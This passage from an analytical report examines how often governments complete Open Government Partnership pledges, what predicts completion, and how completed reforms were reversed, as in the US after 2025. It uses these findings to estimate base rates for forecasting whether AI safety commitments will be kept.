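The true completion rate is probably lower than the rate for the assessed governments, because those without assessments are unlikely to be a random sample. The IRM warned that a place with a working monitoring body may be better governed in other ways too. Larger places were more likely to have at least one assessment of some kind. Of the 44 governments with more than a million residents, 31 had one, compared with 30 of the 59 smaller ones. The gap was wider between experienced and new participants. Among governments active since 2021, 20 of the 22 with several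 plans had an assessment, compared with 41 of the 81 on their first plan.

The IRM used the available assessments to find examples of good practice, and did not calculate a completion rate from them. Even a full set of assessments would be hard to compare with the national figures, because about 40% of the local plans lasted only one year. The IRM found stronger results for the 126 pledges in national plans that local governments carried out themselves, which hints that local governments can do well. But those pledges were chosen for national plans, so they may not be typical either. The national rate is a sensible starting point for predicting whether a local pledge will be completed, though a less reliable one than for a national pledge.

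The same caution applies to any record of AI pledges that comes mainly from companies willing to report on themselves. The completion rate could be accurate for those companies but overstate the rate among all companies that made pledges.

### The London summit pledges

All of these figures come from one partnership, the OGP, which has its own rules and assessors. The OGP had difficulty finding other voluntary initiatives to compare itself with, because similar ones either don't collect pledges or have nobody to check them.

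The exception was the Anti-Corruption Summit in London in May 2016, where Nigeria first promised its company register. Kate Meads and Joe Powell reviewed the summit's pledges in 2021, and the Open Government Partnership (OGP) reported that governments had completed them at a similar rate to pledges in OGP plans. OGP said this suggested that its own rate might be comparable to other initiatives' rates, but called for research on a wider set of examples.

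This comparison is useful for AI because the Seoul commitments also came from an international summit. If governments kept their London promises about as often as their OGP ones, a rate of around 60% may not depend on the OGP's procedures. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one summit, on a subject close to the OGP's own, and because the two sets of pledges overlap, since Nigeria and perhaps others put their London promises into their OGP plans. The London pledges may also have had longer to succeed, as the follow-up appeared five years after the summit and the IRM usually gives its ratings after two. If so, a similar completion rate would mean that governments kept their London promises more slowly.

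## Which pledges get completed and why others stall

The 57% completion rate is an average over very different governments and pledges. To adjust it for a particular case, a forecaster needs to know which traits are associated with completion and how strongly. The Open Government Partnership examined this most thoroughly in its 2021 review, which used regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with one factor when the other measured factors stay the same.

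### What the 2021 regressions found

OGP staff analyzed up to 174 national plans from 74 countries, mostly submitted between 2014 and 2019. For each plan, they calculated the share of pledges that the government had substantially or fully completed, then looked for factors that predicted a high share. The factors they examined included the plan's ambition, whether the head of government's office helped to draft it, and whether a multi-stakeholder forum met regularly while the government carried it out. They also recorded whether an election, a change of power or a change of coordinating agency occurred during the plan.

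Countries differ in many other ways that could affect completion, so the staff controlled for region, political corruption, the freedom of civil society, and membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. To account for a government's general enthusiasm, they also controlled for whether it sat on the OGP's Steering Committee and whether it contributed money to the partnership.

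The results for completion come from pooled ordinary least squares, which combines the plans from all countries and years and finds the straight-line relationship that best fits them.

| Factor | Difference in the share of pledges substantially or fully completed |
|---|---|
| Regular multi-stakeholder forum | 10 points higher |
| OECD membership | Nearly 15 points higher |
| African rather than European country | More than 20 points lower |
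| Head of government's office involved in drafting | Lower, but the evidence is weak |
| Ambition, elections, change of power, change of coordinating agency | No clear difference |

The coefficients measure differences in percentage points. The coefficient for having a forum was 0.10, so if two plans are otherwise alike and the one without a forum has a completion rate of 57%, the one with a forum should have about 67%. The review calls this a "10% higher rate", which a reader could mistake for a rise from 57% to 63%. When the staff counted only fully completed pledges, the coefficient rose to 0.14.

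The coefficients are also gaps between groups, so a forecaster can't simply add them to the 57% average, which already includes plans with forums. If half of all plans had a forum, a ten-point gap would put those plans at about 62% and the rest at about 52%.

### Whether forums help

The forum result is the most practical one in the table, because a government can set up a forum within months but can't change its region or quickly become rich. The result is hard to interpret, though, because governments that care about open government may both hold forums and finish their pledges. In that case, a forum would predict completion without contributing to it.

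The OGP acknowledged that the two controls for enthusiasm deal with only part of this problem. A better measure might be whether a government follows the IRM's advice, but the OGP had too few years of data to include it in the regressions. IRM reports usually make five key recommendations. In 67 plans from 2017 to 2019, nine of them local, members followed just over half of these recommendations on average, though some followed all and some none. The share of ambitious pledges was 26 percentage points higher in plans that followed every recommendation than in plans that followed none.

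The OGP doubted that the recommendations themselves caused this difference. It thought the more likely reason was that governments that follow the advice are more committed or have more staff. The same explanation could account for some of the forum effect. Uptake of about half is also weak evidence that the IRM changes what governments do, since they may have planned some of the changes anyway. In *Process effects of multistakeholder institutions*, by Berliner, Ingrams and Piotrowski, one Mexican participant said the IRM's reports always came six months or a year too late to be useful.

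Cause and effect could also run the other way, since officials are more likely to hold a meeting when they have progress to present and to postpone it when they don't. Comparing the same government before and after it set up a forum would help, but most countries had only two or three plans in the data, so the regression mainly compares different countries. OGP staff got similar results from two alternative models, but neither controls for every lasting difference between countries.

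Two earlier studies found no benefit from this kind of consultation. Falla (2017), in *Why OGP Commitments Fall Behind*, compared 39 plans at their midpoint and found that those with a regular forum had made about as much progress as those without. With so few plans, the effect of a forum could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.2 on a five-point completion scale, within the margin of error, so Falla could easily have missed a modest benefit.

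The other study, by the political scientist Daniel Berliner, appears in the Open Government Partnership's *Advancing Open Government and Evaluating Its Impact*. Berliner won a grant in a research competition that the OGP launched in 2015. He used the first round of IRM reports to analyse 782 pledges from 33 countries. He found that governments that consulted more did not complete significantly more of their pledges, and neither did governments with more civil society groups registered on the OGP's website.

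Estonia's 2014–2016 plan shows how a forum could help. The government set up a council of 13 members, seven of them from outside government, which met every quarter to set milestones and deal with problems. Some of the plan's wording was ambiguous, so the council decided that the government would meet several pledges by improving an online portal for draft laws. By the midpoint the government had substantially or fully completed 19 of 23 pledges (83%), compared with 60% at the same stage of its first plan. But the council wasn't the only reason for this progress, because most of the activities already had funding.

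A regular forum is a good sign, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes the whole ten-point gap. A forecaster can use a forum as a sign of commitment even if it has no effect. Whether it has an effect matters more to a reformer, and it matters a great deal if someone outside sets up a forum for a government that would not have chosen one.

### Rich and well-governed countries

According to the OGP, income was the strongest predictor of completion. Its staff used OECD membership as a "crude proxy" for income. In their regression, the gap in completion between an OECD country in Europe and a non-OECD country in Africa was nearly 35 points.

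OECD members also tend to have less corruption and to hire more officials on merit. The staff dropped both traits from the completion regression because they were so closely correlated with OECD membership. These traits could therefore explain much of the 15-point OECD advantage.

Berliner found some support for that reading. Democratic countries and those with less corruption completed more of their pledges. Economic development made no significant difference once he controlled for the kinds of pledges each country made. He tested these national factors one at a time, so his results don't show which matters most.

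Schnell and Jo (2019), in *Which Countries Have More Open Governments*, used the OGP's entry criteria to measure how open governments were. They found more openness where citizens were better educated and where other institutions could restrain the executive. Countries with dense networks of civil society organisations had more transparent budgets and greater civil liberties, but not better access to information or disclosure of officials' assets. Schnell and Jo did not look at whether governments completed their pledges, so their work supports Berliner's only indirectly, but it also gives national institutions a large role and civil society a more limited one.

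Such conditions would be hard for a voluntary partnership to change. *Learning to Open Government* (2017), a synthesis of five country case studies, concluded that the Open Government Partnership (OGP) had so far had little influence on them.

### Whether ambitious pledges are harder to complete

The 2021 regressions found no significant link between ambition and completion. The estimate was slightly positive when counting pledges that were at least substantially complete, and slightly negative when counting only those that were fully complete. Data on whole plans can't settle the question, so the OGP called for research on individual pledges.

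Some pledged measures already existed. Berliner estimated that an otherwise average pledge had a 52.5% chance of substantial or full completion with the IRM's lowest rating for potential impact, and a 39.9% chance with the highest. He used a hierarchical model, which accounts for differences between countries by giving each its own baseline.

The gap is smaller in later data, collected at the end of the plans. Vossler and Foti (2018), in *When More Is More*, examined 47 plans, mostly from 2014, and reported that governments substantially or fully completed 48% of transformative pledges and 54% of the others. The paper also reports an overall rate of 63%, which should lie between those two rates, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The direction of the difference is probably more reliable than its size.

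Berliner and colleagues sorted 781 pledges from 45 countries by ambition and completion. The pledges came from plans adopted between 2012 and 2014, so many of them were probably also in Vossler and Foti's study.

| | Completed | Not completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 285 | 138 | 67% |
| Less ambitious | 243 | 115 | 68% |

Governments completed ambitious pledges at almost the same rate as other pledges. Of all the pledges, 36.5% were both ambitious and completed, almost exactly the share expected if ambition and completion were unrelated. The paper considers this share low, since governments choose their own pledges and can pick ones that are cheap or already under way.

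Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Berliner's earlier study relied on the IRM's first reports, which came out before governments had finished their plans. An ambitious reform that needs a new law may look like a failure after one year but be complete after two. The definitions also differ. The table groups "moderate" and "transformative" pledges together, so a lower completion rate for the transformative ones might not show. The table also doesn't account for clarity, and if ambitious pledges were more specific than others, that could have offset the difficulty of carrying them out.

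There is little reason to lower the forecast for a pledge that is ambitious but not transformative if the government has two years to complete it. For a transformative pledge, lowering the forecast by a few percentage points seems right, or by more if the deadline is only a year away.

Civil society may also affect the size of the gap. In a summary of his study for the Open Government Partnership's *Ambitions and Realities in OGP Commitments*, Berliner reported that ambitious pledges did just as well as others in countries with large civil society networks. Campaigners may press governments hardest on the pledges that matter most. But Berliner tested six national factors and found this effect for only one. Even if none of the six had a real effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

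### Specific pledges and existing projects

Specificity mattered much more than ambition. Berliner estimated that the chance of completion rose from 22% for the least specific pledges to 58% for the most specific. Some of this difference could come from how the IRM rates pledges, since a researcher can hardly confirm that a government has finished something it never defined. Berliner pointed out that governments may also write specific pledges mainly about small tasks. The advantage did not appear in low-income countries, perhaps because their governments lacked the means to carry out even clear plans.

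Almost all recent OGP pledges are specific enough to verify, so verifiability is less useful than it used to be for predicting which ones governments will complete. It should be more useful for judging AI pledges, because many of them are vague.

Governments were also less likely to complete new pledges than ones that continued existing policies, perhaps because existing projects already had staff, money and political approval.

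### Why pledges stall

Falla's 2017 study looked for the reasons behind the clearest failures, using a sample of 231 pledges that governments had either withdrawn or not started by the midpoint of their plans. IRM reports, which drew on officials, civil society and the IRM's own researchers, did not give enough information to explain 105 of them, leaving 126 with at least one recorded reason.

| Problem | Share of stalled pledges affected |
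|---|---|
| Too little money, staff or technical skill | About a third |
| Poor coordination, or no institution with the power or duty to act | About a third |
| Vague wording, or dependence on another unfinished pledge | About a third |
| The pledge was illegal, redundant or unsuited to the country | About a quarter |
| Weak political support, or a change of government or officials | About a quarter |

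The shares add up to more than 100% because many pledges had several problems. Lack of money was the most common specific reason. Some pledges had no institution in charge, and others had one that did not know it was responsible. Problems with wording had largely disappeared by the second and third rounds of plans.

The reasons governments give for stalled pledges are not always the real ones. A ministry may say it had no money when its leaders chose to spend the money elsewhere. The head of the IRM raised this doubt in the Open Government Partnership's *Beyond the Basics*, after a preliminary analysis attributed nearly half of delayed or unstarted pledges to lack of finance.

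Another problem for forecasters is that Falla coded only stalled pledges. To calculate a likelihood ratio, they also need to know how often the same obstacle affected completed pledges. Perhaps a third of those were short of money too. In Serbia's 2014–2016 plan, for example, the pledges had little or no dedicated funding, and an election led to the break-up of the ministry in charge. Yet the government had substantially or fully completed eight of its 13 pledges by the midpoint. Falla attributed this partly to the prime minister's interest in fighting corruption and joining the European Union, goals that several of the pledges served.

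In Falla's comparison of 39 plans, those with dedicated funding scored about 0.3 points higher on the five-point completion scale, equivalent to moving three in every ten pledges up one level, such as from "limited" to "substantial". Executive involvement and a change of head of state made no significant difference. Funding explained only about 14% of the variation between plans. Falla also counted a plan as funded if the government had copied its pledges from other strategies that already had a budget, so a budget may be another sign that a project was already under way.

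A pledge that has stalled at the midpoint is also far from certain to fail. In the plans that Vossler and Foti studied, the share of pledges not started fell from 11% after one year to about 5% after two, and the share fully complete doubled from 15% to 31%. The share at least substantially complete rose from 45% to 63%. So, assuming that no pledge slipped back, governments caught up on about a third of those that were behind after a year:

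(63 − 45) ÷ (100 − 45) ≈ 0.33

That third is a useful starting estimate for a government pledge halfway to its deadline. The estimate should be lower for a pledge that hasn't been started, because the third also includes pledges with limited progress.

### Elections and leaders

About a quarter of stalled pledges had political problems, yet neither elections nor changes of power predicted completion in the 2021 regressions. These findings can both be true if new governments abandon some of their predecessors' pledges but put more effort into others, so that the average completion rate hardly changes. A study of stalled pledges would leave out the ones completed through that extra effort.

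A different party won Mexico's presidency in 2012, but the new administration found the Open Government Partnership useful for its own reform agenda, according to a study by Berliner and colleagues based on documents and interviews. The administration substantially or fully completed 24 of the 26 pledges in its 2013–2015 plan, though the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism rated only six of them as ambitious.

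The next plan had 11 pledges, eight of them ambitious. In 2017, while the government was carrying it out, investigators published evidence that the authorities had used Pegasus spyware against journalists, politicians and activists, including members of the civil society coalition working on the plan. The coalition withdrew, and work on the remaining pledges stalled. The government completed five of the 11.

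The plan's greater ambition and the loss of the forum may each have lowered the completion rate. The government had also become deeply unpopular and, according to many participants, had lost interest in the OGP before the scandal. One country's record isn't enough to separate these causes, but it does show that a change of power can matter less than a loss of interest by a government that stays in office.

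Berliner and colleagues concluded that membership can influence a country even when the government breaks its pledges. In Mexico, it gave campaigners regular access to officials and brought together groups that later worked on legislation outside the OGP. Collaboration resumed in 2019 under another president. In *The power of partnership in open government*, Piotrowski, Berliner and Ingrams also distinguish direct effects on policy from indirect ones. The indirect effects are a good reason not to judge the OGP by completion alone, but they don't make any particular pledge more likely to be kept.

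The evidence on heads of government is weaker. In the 2021 regressions, plans had lower completion rates if the head of government's office had helped to draft them, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. The OGP suggested that this office is more exposed to political change than an ordinary ministry. Falla found no significant effect, and Serbia's prime minister seems to have helped. A leader's personal backing therefore shouldn't lower a forecast, or raise it much.

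### Which pledges bring early results

In the 2021 review's separate regression for strong early results, ambition was the best predictor, with a coefficient of about 0.3. A plan made up entirely of ambitious pledges would have a rate of strong early results about 30 percentage points higher than a plan with none. Few plans differ that much, but a plan with 60% ambitious pledges would have a rate about six points higher than one with 40%.

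Completion predicted results less well than ambition did, with a coefficient of 0.22. A pledge normally has to be carried out before it can change anything, but governments complete many pledges that were never likely to change much. The link between ambition and results is also partly built into the ratings, because the IRM judges first whether a pledge could bring a major change and later whether it did.

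The rate of strong early results was nearly ten percentage points higher when governments worked with civil society during implementation, even among plans with the same completion rate. Results were somewhat weaker when the coordinating agency changed partway through, although such changes had not predicted completion. The doubts about committed governments apply to these findings too.

The OGP compared policy areas by ambition and early results rather than by completion. Anti-corruption pledges on open contracting, whistleblowing, lobbying and the oil, gas and mining industries were above average on both measures, although the whistleblowing and lobbying figures come from small numbers of pledges. Pledges on education and health were below average on both, but public service pledges that gave citizens a say in how services were run did better than average.

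Pledges on civic space (the freedom to organise, protest and speak out) were at least as ambitious as the average but brought relatively few early results. Fewer than a quarter of members made one in the latest round of plans that the OGP reviewed. Governments that restrict these freedoms are unlikely to pledge to expand them, so the few pledges made may come from countries where progress is easier.

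Pledges on company ownership registers had one of the widest gaps between ambition and results. By 2021, only Armenia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Kingdom had carried one out with strong early results. The OGP attributed this to the reforms' technical difficulty, and Nigeria's long wait for its register suggests that a two-year plan is often too short for them.

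## Pledges that changed little or were undone

The United States completed 31 of the 36 pledges (86%) in its 2022–2024 plan. But the Open Government Partnership's report on the plan, published in December 2025, found that none of them brought significant results, the top level on the IRM's current scale. By then, a new administration had also revoked or reversed the policies behind at least six of the completed pledges.

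### Promising what was already planned

A government can complete more of its pledges by promising what it was going to do anyway. The IRM gave this as a reason for the high completion rate of each of the last two US plans.

| | 2019–2022 plan | 2022–2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | 8 | 36 |
| Substantially or fully completed | 7 (88%) | 31 (86%) |
| With early results | 6 (75%) | 22 (61%) |
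| With the strongest results | 2 "major" | 0 "significant" |

The last row compares ratings from two different scales. A change is rated "significant" only if it looks likely to last, which the older "major" rating did not require.

The White House chose the pledges for the 2019–2022 plan, and civil society had no say. The Open Government Partnership found in its report on the plan that the pledges mostly reflected the government's priorities and included projects that were "going to happen regardless". The wording was vague enough that agencies could largely decide for themselves what counted as completion. When the plan came out, the transparency blog E Pluribus Unum (2019) warned that it would be "foolish" to judge the health of open government by whether the administration completed any of it.

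The IRM concluded that the plan was more fully completed than earlier plans but produced fewer substantial results because it was less ambitious. Two of its eight pledges (25%) made a major or outstanding difference, compared with eight of 52 (15%) in the previous plan, so the number of such results fell but their share rose. With only eight pledges, though, a single different rating would have changed that share by 12.5 percentage points.

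The plan's two successes were also not the ones the IRM expected, since both had looked minor on paper. The IRM found no results from the two pledges with higher potential. One of the successes promised only a report on public access to federally funded research. The first Trump administration made that pledge in 2019, and the pandemic then showed how useful open research could be. The Biden administration published the report in May 2022 and in August told every federal agency to make such research freely available by the end of 2025. So although a change of power can end an ambitious pledge, it can also strengthen a modest one.

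The Biden administration's 2022–2024 plan was much longer, but it had the same weakness. The IRM's notes on individual pledges show that at least 20 of the 36 continued existing work or carried out an earlier law or presidential order. One promised a standard way for researchers to apply for confidential federal data. A 2018 law already required this, and the government had finished it before adopting the plan. By contrast, a pledge to create a new prize competition about future challenges got no further than an initial design because too few people were interested. The plan had too few clearly new pledges to show how new ones would usually have fared.

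The IRM judged that only four of the 36 pledges (11%) had substantial potential. The OGP's average share of highly ambitious pledges is 18%, according to its annual report.

The government also settled what some pledges meant, and so defined its own targets, after work on them had begun. Twelve could not be verified as written. In September 2023, nine months into the plan, the administration set up an Open Government Secretariat, which divided the pledges into 70 smaller ones and found officials to take charge of them. It had to introduce some of those officials to the pledges they were supposed to be leading. The secretariat's work probably helped, and agencies gave it credit.

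Even so, the government completed a smaller share of the vague pledges (8 of 12) than of the verifiable ones (23 of 24). If the IRM had left the vague pledges out, as its 2025 manual now requires, the completion rate would have been 96% instead of 86%.

Some American campaigners were harsher than the IRM. Schuman (2025) wrote in a post, *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, that the objectives were largely "tasks the government had already set for itself". Alexander Howard, who runs E Pluribus Unum, replied that the IRM had left out important failures by the Biden administration. Both had a stake in the process. Schuman had led a federal advisory committee on open government that the next administration disbanded, and Howard had submitted the only public comment on the draft report.

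Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the pledges, so they may have had some effect. A public promise might protect an existing project from cuts or give its staff a deadline. But Berliner and colleagues also concluded that OGP pledges had often been narrow, superficial or things that governments would have done anyway. They cite an earlier study by Berliner and Prakash of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative whose corporate members endorse ten principles. Its members did more than other companies in superficial areas of social responsibility but did worse in costly, meaningful ones.

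When a pledge continues existing work, a forecaster has reason to think it more likely to be completed but to expect less change from it. Such pledges can also make the average completion rate too high an estimate for new promises. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 pledges continue existing work and that governments complete 80% of those, or 32. If they complete 57 pledges altogether, they complete only 25 of the 60 new ones, or 42%. The real numbers may be different, but 57% is too high for a promise to do something new as long as governments complete existing projects more often. The same reasoning applies to companies, whose promises may describe practices they have already adopted.

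### What the second Trump administration undid

The 2022–2024 plan ended in December 2024, a few weeks before President Trump returned to office. The table lists the completed pledges that the IRM found reversed, weakened or in doubt while writing its report in 2025.

| Pledge | What the Biden administration did | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on underserved groups | Revised data standards and trained staff | Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day |
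| Federal sustainability goals | Published plans and scorecards for 30 departments and agencies | Trump revoked the order in January, and the scorecards were offline by June |
| Environmental justice data | Published agency scorecards in 2023 and 2024 | Trump revoked the order in January, and the website went offline |
| Public involvement in agencies' equity plans | Gathered views and issued guidance | Trump revoked the order, and the administration announced plans to roll the work back |
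| Police misconduct database | Launched it for federal agencies in December 2023 | Trump revoked the order authorising it, though a separate state-level index continues |
| Anti-corruption strategy | Began collecting reports on who owns companies | The Treasury announced it would stop enforcing some requirements and later said it expected to delete US companies' data |
| Free access to federally funded research | Agencies wrote access plans and put them on one portal | The portal was offline by June, and policies not yet in force were under review |
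| Scientific integrity | 19 agencies improved or updated their plans | A new order in May gave oversight to political appointees |
| Freedom of information | Updated guidance and launched a search tool | The Justice Department upgraded the tool, but agencies reportedly dismissed staff who handle requests |
| Disclosure by senior officials | Published visitor logs, tax returns and ethics waivers | The IRM saw no sign that this would continue |

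The first six are the clearest reversals and make up 19% of the 31 completed pledges. All ten would make up 32%, but some of the last four may survive. Some agencies, for example, were still making progress on the research policy. These figures are early, because the IRM wrote less than a year after the plan ended and could not say whether several other pledges would last.

Other evidence supports two of the more doubtful cases. *Department of Justice misleads Americans about the true causes and costs of FOIA delays* (2026), a post on Howard's blog E Pluribus Unum, criticised the administration for cutting the staff who answer freedom of information requests. A 2025 post on the blog said the White House was not disclosing visitor logs, ethics waivers or the president's tax returns. The blog is openly critical of the administration, but anyone can check whether the White House publishes these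 records.

All four of the pledges with substantial potential are in the table. Four pledges are too few to show that ambitious ones are generally more likely to be undone, but a single cause could plausibly explain both the high completion rate and the high reversal rate. The plan repeated the Biden administration's own priorities, such as racial equity and climate change. Agencies already supported that work, so the pledges were easy to complete. The next president had campaigned against much of it, so they were also obvious targets for reversal.

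The IRM blamed the lack of strong legal safeguards. A president can revoke an earlier president's order in a day but needs Congress to change a law. One pledge that appears to have survived produced a formal regulation, called for by an act of Congress, on the independence of statistical agencies. The OGP's examples of durable reforms in other countries also tend to have a firm legal or institutional basis. Ukraine has made a system for tracking reconstruction spending part of national law, and a French pledge from 2013 helped create a permanent authority that oversees officials' assets.

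Even a pledge backed by law can be undone. Congress required American companies to report their owners, but the Treasury chose to stop enforcing part of the requirement.

The research pledge is a reason to be cautious about the IRM's own predictions. After the 2019–2022 plan, the IRM expected the gains in public access to have lasting results, but by mid-2025 it was unclear whether the central policy would go ahead as planned.

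### Registers that closed in Europe

Courts can undo a reform too. On 22 November 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the EU rule that gave any member of the public access to registers of company owners. It held that unrestricted access interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access almost immediately, and several other countries followed. Luxembourg reopened its register within weeks, but only to journalists and some professionals.

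These closures are hard to score because the registers still existed and the authorities could still use them against money laundering. Closing them to the public would have broken a promise to publish ownership data, but not a promise to collect it. The reversal went further in the United States, where the Treasury planned to delete the data. Forecasters who predict whether a reform will last need to specify which part of it has to last, and for whom.

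### Worse conditions and departures

A pledge can also lose much of its value without anyone reversing it. For example, a spending database is of little use if the journalists who would search it are in prison. In its 2021 review, the Open Government Partnership (OGP) reported that civic space was declining in most member countries and that journalists and activists were becoming less safe. Five members failed the OGP's Values Check, the first time any had. The OGP's latest annual report says that civic space continued to narrow in many countries.

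Some governments make openness pledges while restricting civil society, and such a government could still have a good completion rate. Brechenmacher (2019), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described complaints by activists in the Philippines about "open-washing", in which a government promises greater openness as a formality while making it harder for citizens to participate or organise.

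The OGP's annual report offers some contrary evidence from a 2025 survey of more than 150 people from government and civil society, most of whom said they felt more positive about political support for open government in their country. But the survey covered people involved with the OGP, so it probably missed many who had given up on it, as some American groups had.

Georgia is the clearest case of the OGP removing a member over restrictions on expression, assembly and civil society. The OGP suspended it temporarily in October 2024 and asked for a plan to address the restrictions. By March 2026 the government had not sent one, according to the Open Government Partnership (2026). In April, the Steering Committee's *Resolution on the Participation of Georgia in OGP* (Open Government Partnership, 2026) made the suspension permanent. Georgia can return only if it meets the entry criteria again.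 The case doesn't belong in a count of broken or reversed pledges, because the decision concerned freedom for civil society and not whether Georgia had carried out its pledges.

The governments of the United States and Israel chose to withdraw from the Open Government Partnership (OGP). Together with Georgia, the two countries made up about 4% of its national members. Other countries are inactive, which means they lost their standing by failing to take part. The annual report does not give a total for inactive countries. An OGP status list from about 2024 listed the Kyrgyz Republic as at risk of becoming inactive.

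The Open Government Partnership (OGP) never decided whether the United States had breached its principles by undoing completed pledges on this scale, because the government left first. In March 2025 eleven civil society groups asked the OGP to put the country under review for "rolling back existing flagship commitments", according to America Labs' *Statement on US Government Quitting Open Gov’t Partnership* (2026). A second letter followed in July. The government withdrew on 15 January 2026, while the inquiry was still open. Less than three weeks later, the Open Government Partnership (2026) told the groups that it had closed the case because the review policy applies only to participating countries.

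The inquiry doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the withdrawal. The Open Government Partnership (OGP) noted that it followed the administration's exit from 66 other international organisations. In its letter, the U.S. General Services Administration objected to outside bodies judging an elected government and to what it called the OGP's "divisive ideological agendas". It also complained that the partnership let governments "project the illusion of reform" without improving much. The two latest U.S. plans give that complaint some support, although the administration itself had removed part of what the second one achieved.

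The record also becomes less complete when members leave. The IRM reports only on current members, so it will not follow up on the remaining American pledges, some of which may still be in force years from now.

### Why there is no reversal rate

No one appears to have measured how often governments reverse pledges after completing them. The IRM rates a pledge soon after the plan ends, so unless a later plan continues the reform, a government could close a promised website the following year without changing the pledge's score. The American reversals are on record mainly because the new administration acted before the IRM had finished its report.

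The 19% figure can't fill the gap. It comes from one country, in the first months of an administration hostile to much of its predecessor's work. One president was behind nearly all of the six reversals, so they can't be counted as independent events.

A proper rate would require someone to draw a random sample of completed pledges and check each one at fixed intervals, say one, three and five years after the plan ended. For each pledge, the researchers would record:

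- whether the reform was still in force, and whether anyone was still using it
- when any reversal happened, and whether a new government, a court, a budget cut or neglect was responsible
- whether the reform rested on a law, a regulation, an executive order or only an agency's practice
- whether the government had replaced it with something better, which should not count as a reversal

The sample would have to include countries that have since left the OGP, or it would miss some of the worst cases. It would also need to include unfinished pledges, to show how many were completed late. If the true reversal rate were 15%, a random sample of 200 completed pledges would estimate it to within about five percentage points. Because one government can reverse many pledges at once, the sample should cover as many countries as possible, though the margin would still be somewhat wider.

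An OGP-backed fund is paying for research into which of Uruguay's past pledges became lasting public policies. Results from one country won't show how often pledges last in general, but the method could be useful elsewhere.

### Whether slow reforms outnumber reversals

In its 2021 review, the OGP addressed the objection that governments might undo their early results. It argued that reversals were "likely to be far outnumbered" by reforms that take years to mature, but gave no figures for either.

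About 20 of every 100 pledges bring strong early results. The United States clearly reversed six of its 22 pledges with results, or 27%. If governments everywhere undid early results at that rate, they would undo roughly five or six of the 20. Slow reforms would match those reversals if only six of the other 80 pledges eventually succeeded, and would outnumber them three to one if about 16 did.

But many of those 80 pledges were never likely to matter, even with unlimited time. About 41 of every 100 pledges are ambitious. If all 20 early successes came from that group, 21 ambitious pledges would be left. Six late successes among those 21 seems realistic. Sixteen would be about three-quarters of them, which is a lot to assume from examples like Nigeria's register. However, some late successes could come from less ambitious pledges, as in the 2019–2022 US plan, and most governments probably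 reverse fewer results than the second Trump administration did. So the OGP is probably right that slow reforms outnumber reversals, but its claim that they far outnumber them is a guess.

The claim looks weak for the 2022–2024 US plan. Fourteen of its pledges had no early results. The IRM found that four of those had no clear connection to open government, and the government had finished another before the plan began. At least six of the remaining nine would have to succeed later, under an administration that has left the partnership, to match the number of clear reversals.

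The balance also depends on how long one waits, because more time allows more reforms to mature but also brings more elections and court cases that can undo them.

A forecaster who wants to know whether a pledge will be completed on time can ignore reversals. For a forecast that it will be completed on time and still be in force a year later, the completion rate has to be multiplied by the chance of survival. With the clear American reversals as a deliberately gloomy estimate, that gives:

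0.57 × 0.81 ≈ 0.46

If governments undid only 5% of completed pledges in the first year, the estimate would be 54%. The lower estimate is more suitable when a reform rests on an executive order and its opponents may soon take power. The 54% estimate suits a reform with a legal basis and support from more than one party. Companies can also weaken a safety framework after publishing it, so a forecast about one should include the chance that it will last.

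## How governments have kept their own AI pledges

Governments have made AI pledges in OGP action plans, where the IRM rates them like any other pledge, and at the international AI summits held since 2023, which have no equivalent of the IRM. Both kinds are more like AI safety commitments than pledges about budgets or company registers are, although most of the OGP pledges concern software that governments use themselves, not the most advanced models.

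### AI pledges in OGP plans

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) files AI pledges under digital governance, a category that also covers disinformation and freedom online. The September 2023 edition of the OGP's *Digital Governance Fact Sheet* counted 62 pledges in this category since 2011. By July 2026 the OGP dashboard had 159, still less than 3% of all pledges. *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the OGP's reform guide, lists 27 members (20 countries and seven local governments) with pledges on decisions that software makes or helps to make.

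Few local governments have made pledges of this kind. Of the 107 with Open Government Partnership (OGP) plans between 2017 and 2024, only 10 promised anything on digital governance, while 94 did on public participation, according to the OGP's local report. Still, Amsterdam, New York and Nantes were much quicker than their national governments to tell the public which algorithms they used. Austin, Texas, has promised a framework for vetting AI tools before the city buys them, with a way for residents to report errors and bias.

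Individual cases are more informative than an average completion rate for digital governance pledges, especially where someone has checked whether agencies used what the government built. An average would combine pledges on AI with pledges on disinformation, and many of the newer pledges are not due yet.

### The UK's records of government algorithms

In its 2021–2023 plan, the UK set out to help people challenge decisions made using algorithms, but its milestones were much less ambitious. According to Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, officials would "gauge the feasibility" of a scoping exercise on existing appeal rights and research what the public knew about them. The published timetable listed an end date for the research that was a month before its start date.

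The IRM rated the pledge complete but found no notable results. Officials did the scoping work and concluded that it was too early to put appeal mechanisms into a data protection bill. The pledge did not oblige the government to act on what it learned. The Open Government Partnership found that all nine pledges in the plan were substantially or fully complete, but that only one had significant results.

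A related policy, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mattered more than the pledge did. The standard is a template on which public bodies record what an algorithmic tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions. The government published it in November 2021, two months before the OGP plan, and the first records followed in June 2022. The IRM described this work under the pledge, although the pledge's text had not promised it. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Action Plan for Open Government 2021-2023 Implementation Self-assessment* (2025) lists promotion of the standard among the plan's highlights.

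The UK government had published only 33 transparency records on its use of AI by January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee's finding reported in LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. In *Use of AI in government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee called progress on transparency slow and said too few departments were reporting.

The number of published records then rose quickly. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments and for arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) described 36 new records, including one for a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. The government also gave departments until the end of 2025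 to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that they did. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

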